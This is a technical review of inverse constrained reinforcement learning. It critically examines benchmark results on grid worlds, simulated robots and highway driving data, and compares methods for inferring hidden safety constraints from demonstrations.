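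GACL's perfect safety record on Walker is also unimpressive, because its robot may have hardly moved. Its reward was 28, less than a quarter of MECL's 127, and varied by less than 1 between runs. The episode ends when the robot falls, so GACL's robot may have fallen at about the same point every time, before it could reach the wall three units behind it. MECL's robot did much more, and it broke the rule in 19% of runs.

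On Ant, all four methods broke the rule in at most 2% of runs, but the best reward was almost twice the worst. The methods would seem equally good if compared only by violation rate.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The paper's main text lists 100 test runs, while the appendix lists 50. With 50 independent runs, zero violations would still be compatible with a true violation rate of about 6%.

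The appendix adds a "±" figure to each violation rate $p$, but these figures are close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. For example, MECL's 40% on HalfCheetah has a figure of 0.24. The figures therefore do not show how much the rate changes between training runs. The significance tests have a similar limitation, because they compare the runs of networks trained with the same seed and then average the p-values over the seeds.

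### Copying the expert with the wrong map

On the grids, the learned constraint can be checked directly against the true one. BC2L, MECL and VICRL all learned policies that closely matched the expert's on the four 7-by-7 maps. However, Liu and colleagues found large differences between the learned and true constraint maps, and in most cases the learned map forbade more cells.

High-dimensional inputs do not cause this over-restriction, since each map has only 49 cells. Poor policy training is also unlikely to be the cause, because the grid versions of these methods use policy iteration instead of PPO. Liu and colleagues' survey describes an ideal objective for grids that removes high-reward trajectories the expert avoided and penalizes every additional prohibition. MECL and VICRL both include a term that should keep the constraint small, but it had only a limited effect in the benchmark.

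Gaurav and colleagues evaluated both the learned constraint and the learner's behavior, using 50 expert trajectories per task and five seeds. In each cell, the first number is the constraint mean squared error, and the second is their measure of how far the learner's visits are from the expert's. Lower is better for both.

| Task | GACL | MECL | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.31 / 1.76 | 0.11 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 0.36 |
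| Grid world B | 0.25 / 1.29 | 0.21 / 2.15 | 0.04 / 1.26 |
| Pole balancing, move right | 0.12 / 1.80 | 0.21 / 12.32 | 0.02 / 1.63 |
| Pole balancing, stay in the middle | 0.25 / 7.23 | 0.27 / 13.21 | 0.08 / 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 / 8.02 | 0.41 / 9.50 | 0.07 / 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 / 14.38 | 0.35 / 7.50 | 0.05 / 10.16 |

The paper's own method had the lowest constraint error on every task. On the two robots, a network that allowed every position would have an error of 0.40, so MECL's 0.41 on Ant is no better than having no constraint. A network that drew a sharp boundary about 0.7 units away from the true wall would have an error of 0.07.

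The second pole-balancing task forbids 30 of the 98 combinations of position and action in the test. A constraint function that allowed everything would have an error of 0.31, and one that output 0.5 everywhere would have an error of 0.25. GACL and MECL had errors of 0.25 and 0.27, so by this measure they learned almost nothing about the true constraint.

These errors must come from the demonstrations or from the way each method learns from them, not from the size of the network. When Gaurav and colleagues trained the same type of network directly on the true constraints, the error was 0.00 on all six tasks.

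The table also shows that a method can match the expert's behavior well without learning an accurate constraint. On grid world B, GACL matched the expert's visits about as well as Gaurav and colleagues' method did, but its constraint error was six times as large. On HalfCheetah, MECL matched the visits best but learned the least accurate constraint. Its robot spent less time near or behind the starting point and more time beyond position 2. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that a better policy step could have made better use of their accurate constraint.

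A method can also find the right constraint without closely matching the expert's behaviour. In the first pole-balancing task, MECL was judged from the training plots to have found the right constraint, although its error varied widely between seeds. Its visits were still much further from the expert's than those of the other methods.

### Conflicting results for the same method

Anwar and colleagues reported that MECL matched the expert on both Ant and HalfCheetah. They scored only the policy, not the position of the learned wall, which explains part of the conflict.

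The tasks also differed. Gaurav and colleagues made the problem harder by putting the wall closer to the start, at −1, but easier by giving the network only the relevant coordinate.

Gaurav and colleagues suggest that MECL did poorly because it may fail on more complex rules, since its developers had tested it only on simple ones. This might explain its results on the second pole-balancing task, but not on Ant, where the rule is again a single threshold. They also suggest that MECL needs separate tuning for each constraint. This seems more plausible, because the team kept most of MECL's published settings but searched over budgets for their own method on the pole-balancing and robot tasks. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from tuning.

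Results differ even when the wall stays in its original place. In the benchmark, MECL never violated the constraint on Ant but violated it in 40% of HalfCheetah runs. Anwar and colleagues counted violations per time step, so part of the difference may come from how violations were measured.

### Regions that leave no trace in the data

A learner can behave well with a poor constraint, mainly because some regions have no effect on behavior. Suppose we add a dead end, Y, behind the starting point in the two-route example. An agent can enter Y, turn around and still reach the goal, but the detour lowers its total reward to −10, so neither the expert nor any sensible learner goes there.

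Once region X is forbidden, the maximum-entropy model assigns the detour through Y a probability of about 1 in 60,000. Forbidding X raises the log-likelihood of 50 demonstrations by about 66, and also forbidding Y adds only 0.0008. The learner's samples will almost never include Y, so the gradient for Y is nearly zero. The network's output for Y depends on its random starting weights and on what it has learned about similar states.

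The constraint error goes up if the network allows Y when the designers forbade it, or forbids Y when they allowed it. The policy and the demonstrations are the same in all of these cases.

Once the network forbids the edge of a large obstacle, the demonstrations also contain no further evidence about the interior, because no permitted path leads inside. This fits the walking experiment by Scobee and Sastry, in which the search marked only some of the obstacle's squares but the predicted walks avoided the whole obstacle.

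Yue and colleagues work out exactly what an expert's policy can reveal. Let $A^r(s,a)$ be the extra reward from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the expert's policy, compared with following that policy from the start. Let $A^c(s,a)$ be the same difference for cost. Their theory accepts a cost function only if it satisfies

$$A^c(s,a)\;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if the expert sometimes takes } a \text{ in } s,\\[2pt] > 0 & \text{if the expert never does, and } A^r(s,a) > 0,\\[2pt] \le 0 & \text{if the expert never does, and } A^r(s,a) \le 0. \end{cases}$$

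The second line covers actions that would have earned the expert more. The expert must have had a reason to decline them, so they need a higher cost. The third line covers actions that would not have earned more, such as stepping into Y, and under a hard constraint it gives them a cost of zero. Yue and colleagues call these actions "non-critical".

The theory sets the cost of Y to zero to keep the constraint as small as possible, although a positive cost would explain the expert's behavior equally well. If the designers did forbid Y, the true constraint violates the third line, so the theory excludes it from the set of acceptable answers.

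Even for the actions in the second line, the expert's policy does not determine the size of the cost. Under a hard constraint, the cost of such an action can be $A^r(s,a)$ multiplied by any positive number. We can learn that the action is forbidden, but not whether its cost is 0.2 or 0.9.

These limits remain even with unlimited data. The theory assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's choice in every state where the expert has a permitted action, which is much more than real demonstrations contain.

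Yue and colleagues saw the effect in experiments on four grids where the agent made a random move 5% of the time. On two of the grids, the overlap between the learned and true maps stopped improving before it was perfect. The missing cells did not affect the expert's best behavior. These maps therefore had too few forbidden cells, while most of the maps in the benchmark had too many. Both kinds of map can produce a policy close to the expert's.

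It is harder to tell whether an unused route is forbidden when it earns the same reward as the route the expert takes. Suppose the expert takes the first of two such routes in all ten demonstrations. Under the maximum-entropy model, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,000 if both routes are allowed, so the second route looks forbidden. But an expert who always picks the first of two equal options would produce the same data. Yue and colleagues treat the unused route inconsistently. In their introduction to the theory it counts as a violation, but it is allowed under the third line of the condition above.

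Zhao and colleagues call the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several constraints can explain the same expert behavior. An error score for a whole map therefore counts both mistakes that a better method could avoid and mistakes that no method could avoid using the demonstrations alone.

### Experts who break the rule

The comparisons so far assume that the expert obeys the constraint. Liu and colleagues also tested the methods with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the robot demonstrations. As this share rose, the learned policies violated the constraint significantly more often and earned less feasible reward. MECL was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

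The two-route example suggests why MECL might work at first and then fail. Suppose some of the demonstrations take route A through the forbidden region X, and the network trains on the exact likelihood without its penalty.

| Demonstrations that cross X | Feasibility the network gives X | Cost of crossing X |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, crossing X still has a high cost, so a policy with a small budget will mostly avoid it. The model predicts that the expert would take route A 73% of the time if nothing were forbidden. Once the demonstrations cross X more than 73% of the time, they no longer show any sign of a prohibition, and the network treats X as fully allowed.

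The benchmark's violation percentages are less severe than they look. A demonstration counts as violating even if it breaks the rule for a single step, so violations in 80% of trajectories could still make up a small fraction of all steps. The violations are also accidents caused by random actions. The benchmark does not include people who break rules because they benefit, as rule-breakers often do, and whose demonstrations would look more like those of an expert with no constraint.

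Gaurav and colleagues did not test their method on poor demonstrations. They expect it would find a different constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. The policy might then look right, but the constraint would reflect the experts' mistakes as well as their rules.

### Noise in the robot's motion

In another test, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robot's state at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The methods were generally robust to the noise until it reached a threshold, such as 0.1.

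The reason may have more to do with control than with learning the constraint. If the noise acts on the robot's position, it adds up over time. Over 1,000 steps, it would typically move a stationary HalfCheetah 0.03 units at the lowest noise level, 0.3 at the middle level and 3.2 at the highest. The wall is 3 units behind the start, so at the highest level noise alone could push the robot through it, even with a perfect learned constraint.

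MECL tolerates the smaller noise levels. Its formula can infer a false constraint when the expert avoids a risky action, but the noise here is the same whatever the robot does, so the expert can't avoid it by choosing a different action.

Moderate noise reduced the violation rates of MECL and BC2L in some cases. Liu and colleagues explain that noise led these methods to learn stricter constraints. Stricter constraints are safer but not necessarily more accurate.

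In grid world A, some random slipping improved the accuracy of the constraint that Gaurav and colleagues learned, but it also made the expert harder to copy. The distance between the learner's and the expert's visits rose from 0.36 without slipping to 0.45 at 10% slipping and 1.13 at 30%.

### Results from newer methods

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL, which lets the user set a confidence level, on the same five robots. They used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, twice the highest level in the benchmark, and repeated each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every task except Pendulum. CA-ICRL also earned more reward during training than the four older methods.

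On Swimmer, this clearly improves on GACL's 42% in the original benchmark, although the newer test allowed episodes of 1,000 steps instead of 500. On Walker, CA-ICRL reached rewards between 1,000 and 2,000 when given enough demonstrations, while the best average in the original table was 127. Longer episodes can explain only part of that difference. If the two papers calculate reward the same way, none of the original Walker policies did the task well.

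More demonstrations helped CA-ICRL, as expected from its design. At 80% confidence on Walker, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with each increase. VICRL had more violations and less reward in all three cases. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues found that confidence levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between safety and reward.

Pendulum remained difficult for every method, possibly because of the noise. If the noise acts on the cart's position, a cart at zero has a 47% chance of crossing the line at −0.015 in a single step, so even a learner given the exact constraint would have trouble satisfying it.

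The CA-ICRL paper also tests the learned constraint separately from the policy. It takes 250 trajectories that obey the true constraint and 250 that violate it, groups them by the feasibility the network assigns, and checks how well the network's confidence in each group matches its accuracy. CA-ICRL was better calibrated than VICRL on four robots and about equal on Pendulum.

A network can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish feasible trajectories from infeasible ones. Half the trajectories in this test were feasible, so a network that gave every trajectory a feasibility of about 0.5 would be almost perfectly calibrated.

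On grids, UAICRL, the method by Xu and Liu, also reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues located HalfCheetah's wall almost exactly, but only when they specified the constraint's form in advance. With their general method, CF-KKT, the robot still spent some time behind the wall. VICRL had no HalfCheetah violations in the benchmark, but it could train in a simulator, while CF-KKT learned only from recorded data.

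## Learning constraints from highway driving data

Researchers invented every rule in the grid and robot tests, but human drivers follow rules that nobody has written down exactly, such as how close to get to the car ahead at a given speed. Recordings of traffic may contain enough evidence to infer these rules. ICRL researchers have mostly used two German datasets of vehicle paths, both taken from drone footage. HighD (Krajewski et al., 2018) covers motorways, and exiD (Moers et al., 2022) covers motorway entrances and exits, where drivers change lanes and respond to each other more.

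In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, HighD supplies the road and the surrounding traffic, while a trained program acts as the expert driver. Gaurav and colleagues instead use the recorded human drivers as the experts. Researchers know the true constraint when the expert is a program, so they can check the learned constraint against it, but the result doesn't show how people drive. Human drivers follow real constraints, but researchers don't have a known true constraint to compare with the learned one.

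The benchmark paper describes its highway task as a test of constraints learned from human drivers' trajectories, although no human drove in the demonstrations. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use the same setup and describe the data the same way.

### A programmed expert in human traffic

Liu and colleagues cut the HighD recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. In each episode, the agent controls one car in a randomly chosen scenario. The other cars follow their recorded paths, so they presumably don't brake or swerve in response to the agent. The agent observes 76 numbers, such as its speed and the distances to nearby vehicles, and outputs two numbers to control the car. It has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting another car.

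The hidden rule is a speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h) in one task and a minimum distance of 20 m from other cars in the other. As in the robot tasks, the demonstrations came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent trained with the rule. An agent trained without it tended to break it for more reward.

Both thresholds are much looser than ordinary advice on safe driving. At the average speed in HighD, about 30 m/s, a car covers 20 m in two thirds of a second, while the usual recommendation is a gap of two seconds, or 60 m. Liu and colleagues tried stricter thresholds and found that they did not work in this environment.

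With speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s (108 and 126 km/h), which are closer to the law in most countries, the agent would have broken the rule before it could act in many scenarios. Liu and colleagues describe the motorways in HighD as having no speed limit, and the agent's car starts at a speed taken from the recording, which was often above 35 m/s. No policy could have improved the violation rate in those scenarios. Discarding the violating runs would also have distorted the demonstrations by removing every scenario with a fast start. The same problem affects any scenario that starts above 40 m/s, though there should be fewer of these.

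Minimum distances of 40 and 60 m failed because even an agent that knew the rule often went off the road to keep such a large gap, which made it useless as an expert.

The values of 40 m/s and 20 m are therefore the ones at which the simulation works, not estimates of what human drivers consider safe.

### Scores on the two highway tasks

The table shows the average feasible reward with its standard deviation, followed by the violation rate, from 50 test runs. Liu and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds.

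| Method | Speed at most 40 m/s | Distance at least 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| GACL | −19.1 ± 3.0 (14%) | −17.0 ± 3.3 (19%) |
| BC2L | −0.3 ± 11.2 (33%) | 3.8 ± 11.3 (33%) |
| MECL | 1.0 ± 11.5 (31%) | 2.2 ± 10.5 (41%) |
| VICRL | −0.9 ± 11.8 (24%) | 4.6 ± 11.7 (31%) |

GACL's cars left the road far more often than the other methods' cars. If leaving the road ends the episode, a car that does so early has little time to speed or get too close to other vehicles. GACL's low violation rates may therefore be partly a result of its cars leaving the road early.

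The rewards of the other three methods are hard to tell apart. On the speed task, MECL's average is 1.9 higher than VICRL's, but the standard error of that difference would be about 2.3 even if all 50 runs were independent. The paper's tests also found no significant difference in reward between VICRL and either BC2L or MECL on this task. On the distance task, VICRL's reward was higher than theirs, but the differences were barely significant, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. Three training seeds are also too few to show how much the results depend on the choice of seed.

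The large spreads suggest that individual drives ended very differently. An average near zero can come from a mix of good drives and complete failures, with few mediocre ones. For example, if half the drives earned 11 and the other half −11, the average would be zero and the standard deviation 11.

VICRL broke the rules less often than MECL, and the difference was significant on both tasks. But it still exceeded the speed limit in 24% of runs. GACL did so in 14%, though the difference between 12 runs and 7 is not statistically significant.

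The methods also failed to prevent crashes, especially on the distance task. A policy that always stayed at least 20 m from other cars would never hit one, so the crashes show that the policies did not reliably keep the required distance. Either the learned constraint or the policy training could be at fault. The benchmark paper plots the learned constraints for the five robots but not for the highway, so it is unclear how close any network came to the thresholds of 40 m/s and 20 m.

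Liu and colleagues also trained an expert that obeyed both rules at once and tested the methods on its demonstrations. The learned policies broke each rule about as often as in the separate tasks but earned much less reward. An agent has fewer ways to earn reward under two rules than under one, so some loss is unavoidable, and the drop does not prove that two rules are harder to infer.

### Later methods on the same tasks

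*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the same two tasks with ten random seeds instead of three. Its probability model suits the highway better than MECL's because the agent cannot predict how the surrounding traffic will behave. The paper shows its highway results as training curves, so they are hard to compare with the numbers above.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues ran CA-ICRL on both tasks at 70% confidence and repeated each experiment 50 times. They report that it had fewer violations and earned more reward than the four benchmark methods, but they too published the scores only as plots. The highway experiments took an average of 95 hours on two A100 GPUs.

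The paper also suggests using the confidence level to find a minimum following gap $d$ that is safe with 90% confidence. For the learned rule to be at least as strict as the true one, $d$ must be at least as long as the true minimum gap. The paper reverses this, saying that the true gap is at least $d$. By that criterion, a learned gap of 10 m would count as correct when the safe minimum is 60 m. The highway experiments also could not establish a safe gap for real traffic, because the programmed expert was following the designers' 20 m rule.

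### The gap that human drivers keep

Gaurav and colleagues used about 100 human trajectories from a single HighD scenario. In their simulator, the agent must drive to the end of a straight road without hitting another car. The benchmark's agent left the road to keep its distance, but this agent cannot, because it controls only its acceleration.

The constraint network's two inputs were the car's speed and its distance to the car in front, measured between the cars' centers. All three methods in the comparison learned that the distance must grow with speed. The table compares their results with the two-second recommendation and the rule from the benchmark.

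| Speed | Gaurav and colleagues | GAIL variant and MECL | Two-second gap | Benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 60–80 m | 60–80 m | 40 m | 20 m |
| 40 m/s | 125–150 m | 160–180 m | 80 m | 20 m |

Dividing the learned distances by the speeds gives gaps of roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds. Measuring between bumpers instead of centers would shorten each distance by about one car length, which makes little difference at these speeds. At 30 m/s, a gap of 3 to 4.5 seconds is 90 to 135 m, or about five to seven times the distance in the benchmark's rule. Constraints from two "HighD distance" experiments can therefore be very different.

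Gaurav and colleagues checked whether each constraint looked sensible and whether it allowed what the human drivers did. Their own constraint did better on both counts. The two baselines assigned a high cost to some very large gaps, which makes no sense as a safety rule, and put more of the human data in the forbidden region. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the difference to their constraint step, which explicitly keeps the expert's cost low.

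### What a plausibility check can establish

A check like this can expose a bad constraint, such as one that forbids a driver from being far behind the next car. It is much less useful for deciding whether a plausible constraint is correct.

The test was easy to pass. MECL and the GAIL variant also found that the gap grows with speed, although both had large errors on several of the tasks with a known constraint. The test was also easier because the network's only inputs were speed and distance, which left it little to learn except a relationship between the two. It could not learn that the gap should be longer in rain or shorter in dense traffic.

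The learned gap is also longer than the recommended one. The drivers may have insisted on at least three seconds, or they may have had no reason to get closer. Suppose a driver is happy to cruise at 30 m/s, and the car ahead is travelling at the same speed 120 m away. The gap is four seconds, but the driver is not enforcing any rule. A learner that is rewarded for reaching the end of the road benefits from arriving sooner, so it accelerates and closes the gap. Because the learner now drives at short distances and the human at long ones, the constraint update treats short distances as forbidden, even though the human was only keeping to a preferred speed.

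A programmed expert is less likely to cause this error because it maximizes exactly the reward that the learner receives. Human drivers also care about comfort and fuel, and they may be distracted or not in a hurry.

Discounting the costs in the human data adds another difficulty. Gaurav and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, so costs late in a drive hardly count. A driver could spend the last 310 steps of a 1,000-step drive in the forbidden region at full cost and have a discounted total of only 0.09. A single step at full cost at the start would add 1, or ten times the budget. The requirement that the human data satisfy the constraint therefore applies mainly to the beginning of each drive.

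The plots also don't show how often drivers enter the forbidden region. They mark every combination of speed and distance that occurs in the human data, so a combination that one driver passed through once looks the same as one where many drivers spent most of their time.

It would be more rigorous than a visual check to learn the constraint from some drivers and test it on others. If the new drivers rarely entered the forbidden region, even when a shorter gap would have saved them time, the constraint would have some predictive value. This still would not prove that the drivers regarded short gaps as forbidden.

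### The lane-change constraint

For ExiD, Gaurav and colleagues selected about 1,000 trajectories from five scenarios. In each trajectory, a driver makes a single lane change with no vehicle in the target lane. The simulator contains no other cars. The agent observes only its signed sideways distance to the center of the target lane and directly chooses its sideways speed.

Their method learned to forbid moving away from the target lane. At +10 m, for example, the car may only move toward the lane at 1 m/s or faster (a sideways speed of −1 m/s or below). At +2.5 m, it may move in either direction. Gaurav and colleagues call this constraint reasonable, and describe the blurred boundary near the lane as the tolerance of a soft constraint. The GAIL variant forbade much of what the human drivers did, and MECL did not find a reasonable constraint.

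The constraint is sensible, but it nearly restates the task. An agent trying to reach a lane already has a reason to move toward it, so a rule against moving away adds little. A passenger would probably care more about a limit on sideways speed, so that the car doesn't dart across. At +10 m, the learned constraint sets a minimum speed toward the lane, but Gaurav and colleagues mention no maximum.

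The experiment removed the other cars, which are the hardest part of the problem. The exiD dataset contains recordings of highway merges, the opening example in Liu and colleagues' survey, but a model trained without the other cars cannot learn from them about the gaps between vehicles.

### Learning from crashes instead of absences

More recent driving work has moved away from the standard ICRL loop. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi et al., 2024) puts a constraint network inside a planner that imitates human drivers. The training data come from inD, which covers road users at intersections without traffic lights, and TrafficJams, which covers congested highway traffic. The method needs neither a known reward nor a simulator for training.

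At each moment, the planner generates a set of candidate paths for the car. One network gives each path $\tau$ a score $r(\tau)$ for its similarity to human driving, and another gives it a feasibility $\zeta(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. The planner then chooses a path with probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\zeta(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{i}\zeta(\tau_i)\,e^{r(\tau_i)}} .$$

This has the same form as MECL's trajectory model, with a learned score in place of the known reward. If two paths are equally similar to human driving but one has a feasibility of 1 and the other 0.1, the planner chooses the first 91% of the time.

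The training labels are the main difference from ICRL. A path gets the label 0 if it leads to a collision, leaves the mapped road, or leaves the car stuck while a safe moving path exists. The candidate closest to the human driver's path gets the label 1, and the remaining candidates get no label. The network is therefore not trained to reject a path just because the driver didn't take it, which avoids the main cause of over-restriction in ICRL. But the designers have to name each kind of failure in advance, and the 0 labels contain no information about unwritten preferences, such as how much distance a driver likes to keep.

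Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues validated the method by letting the planner drive and recording what happened, with results averaged over five seeds.

| Result | inD, no constraints | inD, all three | TrafficJams, no constraints | TrafficJams, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a collision | 29.6% | 24.6% | 36.9% | 27.1% |
| Destination reached without a collision | 60.3% | 69.2% | 61.7% | 67.8% |
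| Average distance between collisions | 194 m | 252 m | 860 m | 1,187 m |

The constraints helped, but the planner still crashed in about a quarter of the scenarios. On inD, the constraint against collisions alone reduced the collision rate to 22.9%, and adding the other two raised it slightly. On TrafficJams, the rate was lowest with all three. These tests measure driving directly, which is more informative than a visual check of a map, but they don't measure whether the feasibility scores match any rule that human drivers follow.

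### A test on HighD without retraining

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learned a constraint from human drivers at an inD intersection and tested it on other roads, including HighD. All the recordings came from drones and gave the vehicles' positions 25 times a second. The network assigns a cost $\phi \ge 0$ to each change from one state to the next, and the model treats changes with a low cost as more likely:

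$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) \propto e^{-\phi(s_t,\,s_{t+1})} .$$

A planner then searches for a route on which every cost stays below 0.05. The route must also satisfy several hand-written rules, including a speed limit of 13.9 m/s and a distance of at least 10 m to the car in front.

The main result is a violation rate of zero for the learned constraint on more than 1,000 test trajectories from HighD and rounD, a dataset of roundabouts. This rate measures how often the planner violated the constraint it was given, so it does not show that human drivers obey the same constraint. A constraint network that allowed everything would also give a violation rate of zero.

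The training objective, as printed, even favors such a network. Geng and colleagues write the log-likelihood as the negative sum of the costs plus a constant, but this constant normalizes the probabilities and so changes with the network. If training treats it as fixed, the best solution is a cost of zero everywhere. The trained network probably did not reach that solution, because by the 24th pass through the data, the forbidden areas in the paper's maps line up with real obstacles. Still, the zero violation rate does not rule out a constraint that is much too loose.

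The violation rate for the learned constraint is also of little use for comparing planners, because all four had a rate below 0.1% on a second inD recording. In Geng and colleagues' table, DRIVE has the third-lowest average violation rate over all the rules on both inD recordings, although they say it had the lowest.

The planner does less well when judged by the hand-written rules. On HighD, it broke the collision rule 4.58% of the time and the speed and motion rules 3.62% of the time. The 50 km/h speed limit is unsuitable for a motorway. It is less than half the average speed in HighD, so a car that obeyed it would be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

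Drivers' differing preferences remain a problem for all of this work. Shah and colleagues use urban traffic to motivate MOCI, their 2026 method for separating individual preferences from shared rules. Some drivers are aggressive, some are cautious, and some take a longer route for the scenery, but all must follow the same speed limits and lane boundaries. If MOCI worked on HighD as well as on small grids, it might be able to tell a preferred cruising speed from a minimum gap.

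## Whether a separate constraint function is needed, and whether it transfers

PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy on the reward minus the cost times a multiplier. ICRL also learns the cost, so it adjusts both the cost and the multiplier, which affect the policy only through their product. In 2024, Hugessen and colleagues argued that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can learn this product directly as a single penalty. Their argument is strongest when the agent will do the same task as the expert, and weaker when the agent has a new task or a different robot has to obey the same rule.

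### A constraint as a penalty on the reward

Write $J_f(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of any function $f$ under policy $\pi$. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian in the policy step is

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-\alpha\big) \;=\; J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)+\lambda\alpha .$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximizes the reward $r-\lambda c$. In the two-route example, the constraint function assigns 0.9 to crossing region X, and route B is better once the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 1.11. Subtracting any penalty above 1 from the reward for crossing X has the same effect without a multiplier.

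ICRL also has to find the cost. Leaving out entropy terms, and measuring the learner's cost against the expert's instead of a fixed budget, the full problem is

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big].$$

Hugessen and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ is redundant if multiplying any candidate cost function by a positive number gives another candidate. Setting $\lambda=1$ turns the larger problem into the smaller one, so the larger one can do at least as well. But if some $c$ and $\lambda$ solve the larger problem, then $\tilde c=\lambda c$ is itself a candidate, and the smaller problem does equally well with it. What remains is

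$$\max_{\tilde c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J_{r-\tilde c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\tilde c}(\pi)\big],$$

which is inverse reinforcement learning for a reward with a known part $r$ and an unknown part $-\tilde c$.

A network with a sigmoid output does not meet the condition, because its output cannot exceed 1. If crossing X earned an extra 5, a penalty of at most 1 would not deter the agent. Hugessen and colleagues therefore remove the sigmoid. One version clips the penalty to between 0 and 20. Another uses an output function that shrinks negative values, and adds a loss term that keeps the penalty on the expert's steps near zero. Both versions limit negative penalties because a negative penalty would be a bonus, and the agent could then learn the task from the network instead of the prohibition.

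The proof shows that the two problems have the same optimal value, but a penalty does not always determine the policy. Under a soft constraint with a budget of 0.05, the best policy in the two-route example takes route A about 5.6% of the time. The corresponding multiplier makes both routes equally good, so an agent with only the corrected reward could take A at any rate and still be optimal. Hard constraints avoid this problem because any sufficiently large penalty works.

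### Experiments with the simpler method

Hugessen and colleagues tested their method on the five benchmark robots, with five seeds and five million simulator steps per run. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that reuses stored experience. Their basic version clips the penalty. The full version instead uses the extra loss term and separate value networks for the reward and the penalty. It also periodically resets the last layer of the penalty's value network because the penalty, unlike the reward, keeps changing during training.

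The comparison pooled results over all five robots and used four summary statistics. Both the basic and full versions had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics, and the full version also earned significantly more feasible reward on all four. The results were less clear for individual robots. On three of the five, at least one version clearly earned more feasible reward than MECL at a similar violation rate, but on the other two the confidence intervals overlapped.

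Most of the improvement from the basic to the full version came from the loss term, especially on Walker. The separate value networks and the resets helped slightly, and only in combination.

Earlier experiments suggested that a multiplier makes a method more tolerant of bad demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. Their full method and MECL both had violation rates near zero. The full method usually earned more feasible reward, but the difference was significant only at 20%. GACL, which also adds a learned term to the reward, earned no feasible reward. Its failure in the original benchmark may therefore come from how it trains that term, not from the lack of a multiplier.

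The comparison with MECL is confounded because the MECL code used PPO and the new method used SAC. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild MECL with SAC, but their version performed worse than the published one, and none of six combinations of learning rates worked well on every robot. They acknowledge that they cannot conclude their approach is better in all cases. The results still show that a method can do well on this benchmark without a multiplier.

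A follow-up blog post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applies the method to Duckietown, a learning environment for small driving robots. The known reward is for speed, and the hidden rule is to stay in the right-hand lane. The expert is a program that knows the exact positions of the robot and the lanes. In simulation on a large loop, an agent trained with the method spent nearly twice as much time in the correct lane as one trained on speed alone, but it still left the lane. Agents trained on a hand-designed reward, or on a reward learned from scratch, stayed in the lane better but hardly moved.

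The best policy from simulation then made a few successful turns on a real track built to resemble the training loop. This test transferred a finished policy to a real robot without using the learned penalty to train a new one.

### How much data each approach needs

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replied with a theoretical comparison. They call the learned penalty a reward correction. In their setting, the learner can sample any action in any state to estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy. The number of samples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is at most on the order of

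$$\underbrace{\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{reward correction}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{cost function}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The factor $\sigma$ grows when some action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's. Apart from $\sigma$ and the constants, the bound for the cost function is larger by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99.

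Learning a cost function takes more samples than learning a correction because the learner must estimate how much each action would have earned. The cost function has to assign a cost to an action only if that action would have earned more than the expert's, which is difficult to determine when the difference is small. A correction doesn't require this estimate, since it is acceptable if it makes the expert's actions at least as good as all the others.

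These formulas are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a cost function always takes more data. They also bound different errors, one in a reward correction and the other in a cost. In experiments on four grids, though, the reward correction converged faster than the cost function in the environment where they were learned.

### When the reward or the dynamics change

Suppose a shortcut through region X earns an extra reward of 1, and training has given X a penalty of 2. The shortcut changes the agent's total reward by $1-2=-1$, so the agent stays out of X. If the shortcut earns an extra 5 in a new task with the same penalty, the agent gains $5-2=3$ by taking it, so it crosses X.

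A constraint can adapt to the new task without a change to its cost function. If crossing X costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, PPO-Lagrangian raises the multiplier until the agent crosses in at most 5% of runs. This requires a multiplier of about 1 in the old task and about 5 in the new one.

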